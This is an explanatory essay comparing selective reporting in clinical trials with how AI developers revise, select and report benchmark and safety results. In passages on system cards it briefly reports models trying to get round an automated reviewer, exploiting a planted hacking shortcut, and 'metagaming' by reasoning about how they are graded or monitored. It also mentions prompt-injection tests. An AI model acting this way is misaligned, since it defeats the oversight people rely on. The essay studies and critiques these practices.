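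Another group of investigators complained that counting each measurement date as a separate outcome exaggerated the amount of switching. That may be fair when comparing totals, but the date matters when investigators can choose among several dates, as the four-week result in the blood pressure example shows. The team acknowledged two coding errors of its own among 756 discrepancies. It also added two outcomes to its own study after it began, and declared both.

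Only eight research teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and only the *BMJ* formally corrected a trial's outcomes. The editors of *Annals* had rejected much of the criticism, but they adopted a rule that would make the next audit easier. According to Lewis, in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*, the journal began requiring authors to publish their original protocols, and any changes to them, with their results.

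### The changes to GPT-6 Astra's launch figures

No comparable audit of AI developers is possible yet, because they rarely publish a plan to audit against. For GPT-6 Astra, critics had to rely on archived copies of OpenAI's launch post, which Forlini used to trace changes to the text. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. The company first blamed a bug in its publishing software and then an internet outage. It later said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

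Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the copies saved between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. In the next copy, from 5:20 p.m., it was 2%, and four other metrics had also changed. By the following evening, the rate was back at 4.2%. The table shows the main changes Forlini found in the published post.

| Figure | Successive values | Effect of the first change on Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2%, 2%, 4.2% | Larger as a ratio, smaller in points |
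| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2%, 9.4%, 12.2% | (Same comparison) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8%, 78%, 83% | Larger |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83%, 80.5%, 83% | Larger |
| Internal version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5%, 11.5% | Smaller |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6%, 58.1% | Smaller |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5%, 56.4% | Smaller |
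| Coding, Astra | 57.7%, 57.9% | Slightly larger |

The change on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, helped Astra most against Anthropic. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 rose from 9.8 to 19.6 points before settling at 14.6. OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards rather than running the tests itself, so it is odd that Fable 5.1's score changed twice in about a day. The changes on HealthBench Professional, however, favoured Anthropic, and the change on ExploitBench, a hacking test, favoured OpenAI's older model.

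An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the models available to users perform. Noise of that size would hardly matter for a score near 60%, but it could be as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A buyer comparing figures of 2% and 4.2% would then have little reason to prefer either.

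Chance alone does not seem to explain the hallucination figures either. Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8, and both then returned exactly to their earlier values. This suggests that OpenAI changed something common to both tests, perhaps the grader or the set of questions, and then changed it back. If so, the 2% and 4.2% figures may measure slightly different things. Sol's rate went from 2.9 times Astra's in the first version to 4.7 times in the second, a large change in the comparison.

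Outside researchers disagreed about how suspicious to be. Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers, said rerunning tests under different conditions helps companies' marketing. People in the industry call this practice "benchmaxxing", and Forlini suggests it could explain the 0.2-point change in Astra's coding score, which was much too small to matter to a customer. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the updates, because the model, its settings and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He still wants companies to report what changed about the test whenever they revise a score.

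Both views could be right, since a rushed launch produces real errors to fix and also several versions of each score to choose from. The direction of the changes doesn't show why they were made, because some helped Astra and others hurt it. The changes to primary outcomes in the Danish trials were similarly mixed, and their even split was compatible with several motives.

These changes can't be shown to be outcome switching, because OpenAI had published no plan for which tests it would report or how it would run them. The closest thing to a rule was the post's note that scores are the maximum at any effort setting. OpenAI told Forlini that it was considering restoring Sol's ExploitBench score to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from an effort setting that customers can't buy. That reason is sensible, but it adds a condition that wasn't in the note. A maximum also tends to overstate performance.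 If five effort settings are equally good, the highest of their five scores will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average.

The archived copies show that OpenAI revised published results, including a headline safety figure and a competitor's score, apparently without telling readers of the post. They don't show whether OpenAI was making an honest correction or looking for more favorable numbers.

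### OpenAI's change log and retired tests

OpenAI handled revisions much better in the system card for the same model. The card opens with a dated change log, and OpenAI repeats several entries next to the results they affect. The entry on the misconfigured HealthBench tests describes an ordinary correction, because OpenAI kept the same outcome and gave the date and a reason.

However, the entry doesn't give the old values, so readers need an older copy of the card to see how much the scores changed. It also doesn't explain what the misconfiguration was. A trial report with a similar correction would leave doctors wondering whether the error had affected other results.

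The same section on health shows how a developer can avoid selective reporting. OpenAI reported results on all four variants of HealthBench, including one on which Astra and Sol scored the same. It could have published only the result on HealthBench Professional, which it considers more informative than the three older variants and on which Astra improved on Sol by 4.2 points.

The log also records changes to the tests themselves, including the September updates to five alignment tests. Sol tried to get round the automated reviewer in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one. On the planted hacking shortcut, its rate rose from 55.4% to 59.6%, but OpenAI describes the first figure as substantial attacks and the second as attempts, so they may not measure quite the same thing. Astra's rate was zero on both versions of both tests. Because OpenAI published both sets of results,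 readers can see that the updates made Astra's advantage look slightly bigger. However, OpenAI described the new versions as "slightly updated" without explaining what it had changed or why, which would not meet CONSORT's requirement to give reasons.

Another entry, on OpenAI's September 9 revision of its section on "metagaming", is harder to assess. Metagaming means that a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of just doing the task. OpenAI removed a chart comparing metrics "to reduce confusion" and added examples of the models' reasoning. It disclosed the removal, so this isn't a hidden switch, but a reader who sees only the current card can't tell whether the chart was confusing or just unflattering. Keeping the old chart in an appendix would have let readers judge for themselves, with little extra work for OpenAI.

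Developers also drop tests from one card to the next. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", and explained that recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to perfect to distinguish between models. Astra would probably have scored very well on both, so OpenAI is unlikely to have dropped them to make the model look better. But nobody outside the company will notice if a future model gets worse on them.

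Readers can compare a developer's new card with its previous one, and it's reasonable to ask why a test disappeared without explanation. One example is the false-premise heading, which is missing from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1. But a previous card isn't a protocol, because the developer doesn't promise to repeat its tests. Without such a promise or evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, the omission isn't outcome switching.

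### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that measures popularity rather than safety. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent, as chess ratings do.

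Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that LMArena let some companies test many unreleased models and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. They collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, which also competes on LMArena.

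"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured how much private testing could help by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Chatbot Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In either case, a company that published only the higher score would gain several places.

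LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. The margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of roughly 11, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But this doesn't rebut the criticism that a company can benefit from ordinary noise if it gets several attempts. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about twice its standard error, so some of it was probably a real difference in how much users liked them.

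The two sides disagree most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants and keeps the best. Their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen that amount arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, a company that tested 50 identical models and collected 3,000 votes on each would gain only about 11 points.

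LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes choosing a better model from choosing a score that is high by luck. Suppose ten variants differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The top score will be about 22 points above the variants' average true quality. About 11 of those points are real, because the top scorer probably is a better model, and the other 11 are luck. LMArena considers choosing the better model a service to developers and users, and argues that the effect of luck fades as new users vote on the released model.

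That argument is largely persuasive for a model that stays on the leaderboard. If the score pools all votes, an 11-point advantage based on 3,000 votes would shrink to about 5.5 points after another 3,000. The argument is less reassuring at launch, when newspapers and customers are most attentive. Most safety benchmark scores also aren't corrected this way, because developers run the benchmarks before release and nobody adds new data to the published score.

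LMArena also denied having a secret policy, saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it published a score only for the model the developer released. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thought this missed the main point because a company could still choose its highest-scoring variant and leave the others unpublished. That would reward gaming and deprive the public of useful information about how well the company builds models.

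There was no public record of which variant Meta intended to release, so this isn't outcome switching. It more closely resembles a drug company running 27 trials and publishing one. Even that comparison goes slightly beyond the evidence, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores and therefore couldn't show that Meta had picked the highest. They could show how many attempts it had made and that the rules allowed it to pick. (Meta faced a separate accusation over Llama 4, that it had published benchmark results from an internal version rather than the one it released. It denied this, but according to Forlini, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.)

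Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena promised a milder change. If a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena will label the released model's score "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes. A company that tests ten will get no label, although the highest score among ten identical models is expected to be 1.5 standard errors too high by chance alone.

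## Sponsor bias and who runs the test

A developer that can pick the best of several scores usually also decides which rival models to include, how to run them and which tests to use. Drug companies have similar control over their trials, where medical researchers have measured sponsor bias, the tendency of studies to favour the product of whoever paid for or ran them.

A sponsor can bias a trial without committing fraud, such as inventing patients or altering their readings. The company with the blood pressure pill could compare it with half the usual dose of a rival pill, report every reading accurately and still get the better result. An inspector who checked the report against the patients' records would find nothing wrong. The bias may even be unintentional, since the company's scientists know their own drug best and will tend to use it well.

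### Antipsychotics that beat one another

By the early 2000s, the makers of newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia had paid for many trials comparing their drugs with one another's. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) found reports of 42 trials comparing these drugs, 33 of them funded by companies. In the abstracts of 30 funded trials, they replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and hid the doses. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors then rated which drug each abstract favoured.

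The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%). If each drug had an even chance of winning, sponsors would do at least this well only about four times in a million. Peer review made no visible difference, as the sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, also about 90%.

Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid. Two drugs can't each be better than the other, so these results can't all be explained by companies testing their drugs only against weaker ones.

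Two of the researchers read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors, and looked for choices that could have biased the results. Some of the clearest examples involved dose. Studies from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without extra benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials. Competitors consistently used higher doses of risperidone, and some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was its most effective dose.

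The choice of patients could also affect the results. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years by the time several newer drugs were ready to be compared with it. Investigators seldom reported whether they had excluded patients whom risperidone had already failed to help. A trial that includes many of these patients will probably make risperidone look less effective.

Companies also had some freedom in the analysis. In two trials, investigators would call a drug equivalent to its rival if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect. Many reports described the sponsor's good results at length and put the bad ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. Some companies presented one trial on several conference posters with different first authors, which could make it look like several independent studies.

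Heres and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, because they couldn't prove that any of these choices changed a result. They also excluded trials without company funding from the blinded ratings, so the 90% figure has no baseline. The contradictions between trials of the same drugs are stronger evidence.

### Trials that never reached the journals

A sponsor can also run a fair trial and then not publish it. Journal readers can't detect this, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can, because companies seeking approval for a drug must report all their later-stage trials to the agency. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and looked for the matching journal articles.

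| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA's files covered 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. On average, the drugs looked 32% more effective in the published articles than in the full set of trials, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

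Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. So the study measures how misleading the published record was, but not how much sponsors contributed to that. The 11 negative trials that were published as positive are harder to blame on journals alone, because whoever wrote the papers presented the results that way.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated their study with four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They found that journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% by their count for the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by about a fifth, down from about a third. Rules on registering trials and reporting their results came in between the two groups of drugs and probably helped. But the newer trials were also about three times as large,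 and large trials are harder to leave unpublished.

The problem remained with vilazodone, one of the four drugs. It had two positive trials and five negative ones, and only the positive ones appeared in journals.

### How large the effect is across medicine

Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues note that researchers have found similar but less severe bias in trials of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety. A broader Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

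Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

The review found no difference between company-sponsored and other studies in randomisation, follow-up or selective outcome reporting. Sponsored studies more often had adequate blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is getting which treatment. Outcome switching may therefore be as common among academics as among companies. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain the companies' advantage. This makes sense because those checks mostly cover how well investigators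 carried out a trial, and a trial with a badly chosen dose of the rival drug can pass them all.

The review states that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but a comparison of existing studies can't prove that sponsorship is the cause. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, while academics test more drugs that are unlikely to work. This could explain some of the 27% difference.

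The effect is also uncertain for harms and for the results of systematic reviews, which combine earlier studies. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but only four papers covered this, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) is compatible with a large bias or none. Another Cochrane review found no evidence that systematic reviews with financial conflicts of interest got different results, although only two studies addressed the question. The reviews with conflicts were still about twice as likely to draw conclusions that favoured the treatment. Reviewers work from other people's published numbers, so they probably have less room to change the results than to describe them generously.

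### The same choices in model evaluation

The antidepressant study would be hard to repeat for AI, because no public file lists every test a developer ran on a model. The individual mechanisms of bias are easier to recognise, and the table matches each one with a case from OpenAI's reporting on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What a drug company chooses | What an AI developer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
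| Doses | Effort settings and harnesses | Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness and 63% with the standard one |
| The comparison drug | Which rivals to list, and where to get their scores | The launch post gave three successive scores for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| The primary outcome | Which tests to build and feature | Astra's failure rate was 18 times lower than Sol's on OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, but attacks succeeded only about 3 times less often on Gray Swan's |
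| The analysis | Denominators, graders and units | Sol's rate of getting round an automated reviewer was 0.29% in the launch post and 5% in the system card |
| Which trials to publish | Which tests to leave out | OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests that recent models had saturated |

None of these cases proves that OpenAI set out to flatter Astra, but they show roughly how much each choice can matter. If a developer ran its own model with the powerful harness and a rival's with the standard one, it could create a 37-point gap even if the two models were identical. This would be like giving the rival drug at the wrong dose. Running a rival at lower effort would matter less on a test of factual recall, where Fable 5.1 loses only about one point at its second-highest effort setting.

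A developer that copies a rival's score from a leaderboard spends little and avoids accusations of mishandling the rival's model. But the leaderboard may have used different instructions or tools, so using its score is like comparing patients who took a new pill with patients from a different trial. The error can favor either model. If the leaderboard ran the rival at maximum effort, for example, the rival might look better than it would in the developer's own test.

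Tests built in-house don't always favour the builder either, and SimpleQA is probably slightly unfair to OpenAI's own models.

A developer can also gain by featuring tests that suit its model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that several Claude models did better than their general ability would predict on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Anthropic would therefore benefit from a launch table with more coding tests, and Google from one with more image tests, even if both companies ran every test fairly.

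### Epoch AI's test for strategic reporting

Ho and two co-authors work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the other two work at Google DeepMind. The team also used its method to check whether developers optimise models for the benchmarks they publish, or publish only those that make their models look good.

The method puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

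score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

They then compared benchmarks for which at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score with benchmarks that none of the eight had reported. If developers were gaming the benchmarks they report, models should look more capable on the reported ones. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine reported and ten unreported. To put both groups on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both as an anchor, and they repeated the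 analysis with different anchors.

Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a gap equal to two or three months of progress at the leading models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues then split the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each anchor, to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so they found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

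With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a real effect. A rough calculation from the average p-value suggests that an observed gap would have been significant only if it reached 0.2 to 0.25 units. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, so a developer could move up several places in the ranking because of a bias that this test would probably miss.

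The study also compares benchmarks rather than testers. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, with the same setup for every model, so any inflated score a developer had published on those would not have entered the analysis. And a benchmark counted as reported for every company's models once a single developer had reported it, which would dilute any effect. A more direct study would pair each developer's published score with an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark, and check how often the developer's was higher and by how much.

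The other evidence is mixed. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which gave it many chances at a good score, and Astra's lead on prompt injection shrank when Gray Swan supplied the attacks. But outside tests have supported OpenAI's claim that Astra was an improvement. On the evidence so far, developers' figures seem more reliable about whether a model has improved than about how much.

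### Outside evaluators and their dependence on developers

One remedy is to have someone other than the developer run the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025 by testing each other's models, but a competitor also has an interest in the result. An evaluator with no competing product still needs money, access to the model and permission to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

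The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has been unusually open about such terms. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Evidently, an evaluator can publicly criticise a company even when it depends on that company for access.

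In October, METR's next review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report lacked these examples, much as doctors who read only the published antidepressant trials lacked the results of the unpublished ones.

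Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. That is reassuring about this review, but less so about reviews in general. If a developer vetoed a review, the public might never learn that it existed, and the published reviews would then be a favourable sample, like the published antidepressant trials. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this.

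In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard to achieve, because an evaluator who needs to see a company's internal data depends on the company to provide it.

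METR published two assessments based on the deeper access in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. They also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

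The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

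Deeper access can therefore leave readers with less evidence they can check themselves. The October reviewers saw one document and published their review without redactions. The November team saw far more, but readers have to take much of it on trust. Deeper access is probably still better if the evaluator is competent and independent, because otherwise readers would have to trust the developer alone, but it makes the evaluator's independence more important.

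In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

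These ties are a fair reason for caution, but METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest that the ties haven't made METR deferential. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic offered METR access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

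Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal system, which they call frontier AI auditing. Outside auditors would rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They would grade their confidence on four "AI Assurance Levels". The first corresponds to the best current practice. The second is the near-term goal for the leading companies, and at that level auditors would see more and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

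Several parts of the proposal address sponsor bias. Auditors could set their own measures instead of checking the company's, which would limit the company's control over outcomes. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If the public version had to be redacted, the company's board and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. A separate body would oversee the auditors, much as one oversees the accountants of American public companies.

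Funding is the least settled part. If the developer pays, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The proposal calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits, but it may be hard to find funders with enough money and no stake in the result.

### What a declaration of interests can do

Readers can learn from a declaration of interests who paid for a study and what ties its authors have, but the declaration doesn't remove the bias. Heres and colleagues identified the sponsors of the antipsychotic trials from the trial reports, so other readers could have too, yet the sponsors' drugs still won 90% of the time. Readers also can't tell from a declaration how far to discount a result. Cochrane's figure of 1.27 is an average, so a doctor can't use it to work out whether a particular trial is biased.

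Declaring who ran the tests adds little to a system card, since the developer's name is already on the cover. It is much more useful in an outside evaluation, where ties to the developer are harder to see. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described their circumstances, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero on selection and pay, including all seven by METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Safety Institute.

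METR's 2026 statements go well beyond this by disclosing whether the company could veto or redact the text and whether it did. They can also show that a conclusion depends on hidden evidence, which is more useful than a list of friendships and grants. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

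Declarations also help readers decide which studies to examine more closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. Google DeepMind paid for Epoch AI's benchmark study and employed two of its five authors. The study found no significant gaming, which suits a company that publishes benchmark scores. That is a good reason to check the sample size, though not to reject the finding. The study covered 19 benchmarks, which are too few to settle the question.

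## Preregistration of trials and of model evaluations

A declaration of interests shows who had a reason to bias a study, but readers need the dated plans in trial registries to find out whether anyone did.

### How trial registration works

Before a trial starts, its sponsor registers it on a public site such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The record lists the trial's purpose, design, locations and eligibility rules, along with its primary and secondary outcomes and when investigators will measure each one. When the sponsor edits the record, the site keeps the old version with its date, so a critic of the blood pressure trial could see that the primary outcome was the twelve-week reading in March but had become the four-week reading by November.

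ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, under a 1997 law that covered only treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. In 2004, leading journals announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. The rule took effect in July 2005 and covered trials that started after that date. It was a powerful threat because sponsors and academics both need publications.

Congress went further in 2007 with the FDA Amendments Act, which requires sponsors to register most later-stage trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, and normally to post a summary of the results within a year of completion. The detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the registry's more than 500,000 studies still fall outside the law, including early drug trials and studies of behaviour.

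### The fall in positive heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

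One explanation is that investigators could no longer choose their best result as the main finding. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If their investigators had been free to present that benefit as the main finding, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked positive, which is very close to the earlier rate.

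However, the comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall equally well, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. A switch from placebos to stronger comparison drugs is an unlikely explanation, since about 60% of trials used placebos in both periods.

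The study's tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist, so most of them probably chose their outcomes before anyone could register them. Only one of those 18 found a benefit. Late registration could still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes after seeing the data, but it can't have influenced the original plans.

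A change in the type of outcome doesn't explain the fall either. The earlier trials more often measured outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than death rates. But by a rough sorting of the listed outcomes, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but nobody can tell how much from these 55 trials.

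### Late and missing results

The 2007 law had a clearer effect on what sponsors disclosed, at least for products that reached the market. Two studies compared trials behind FDA approvals before and after the law applied to them. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions, and *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covers high-risk heart devices.

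| Trials behind FDA approvals | Registered before the law | Registered after | Results posted before | Results posted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric drugs | 64% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| High-risk heart devices | 50% | 98% | 15% | 84% |

Companies had an unusually good reason to comply in these cases, since they were asking the agency that enforces the law to approve their products. Sponsors in general complied much less often. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, described compliance as poor and not improving, and thought weak enforcement was the likely reason. Their main figure, as reported in The Publication Plan's *Less than half of US clinical trials report results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), was that 40.9% of the 4,209 trials due to report results did so on time.

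Many trial results still go unreported. On March 30, 2026, the FDA (2026) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or hadn't completed a quality review. According to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026), an FDA analysis found that 29.6% of eligible studies had submitted no results, although the agency can seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The earlier figure counts late results as failures, while this one counts only missing results, so the difference between them doesn't show that compliance has improved since 2020.

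Posted results don't always match the published ones either. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the two for late-stage trials in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. A registry lets people find such discrepancies, but only if they compare its entries with the publications.

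### The argument for registering model tests

The argument for preregistering AI model evaluations is that developers can choose among many metrics and settings, and readers can't see how they chose. A time-stamped plan would make the choice visible, so developers would choose more carefully or readers would interpret the results better.

Developers clearly have many choices in how they evaluate a model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter by simulating anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro varied the model, the prompts and the treatment of outliers, among other things, to get 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, a researcher could conclude that models show strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Vaccaro thinks ordinary benchmarks leave less freedom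 because their questions and metrics are fixed, but a developer's own hallucination test is closer to her experiments than to a standard benchmark.

Readers often lack the information they need to see these choices. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Developers may disclose more than academics, but Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain in *PREP-Eval* that recent system cards include very little about why the developer selected its tests or whether it ran others.

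Publishing code seems to be no substitute for preregistration. As Vaccaro points out, another researcher could use the code to repeat the published run, but couldn't learn about the runs that the developer discarded.

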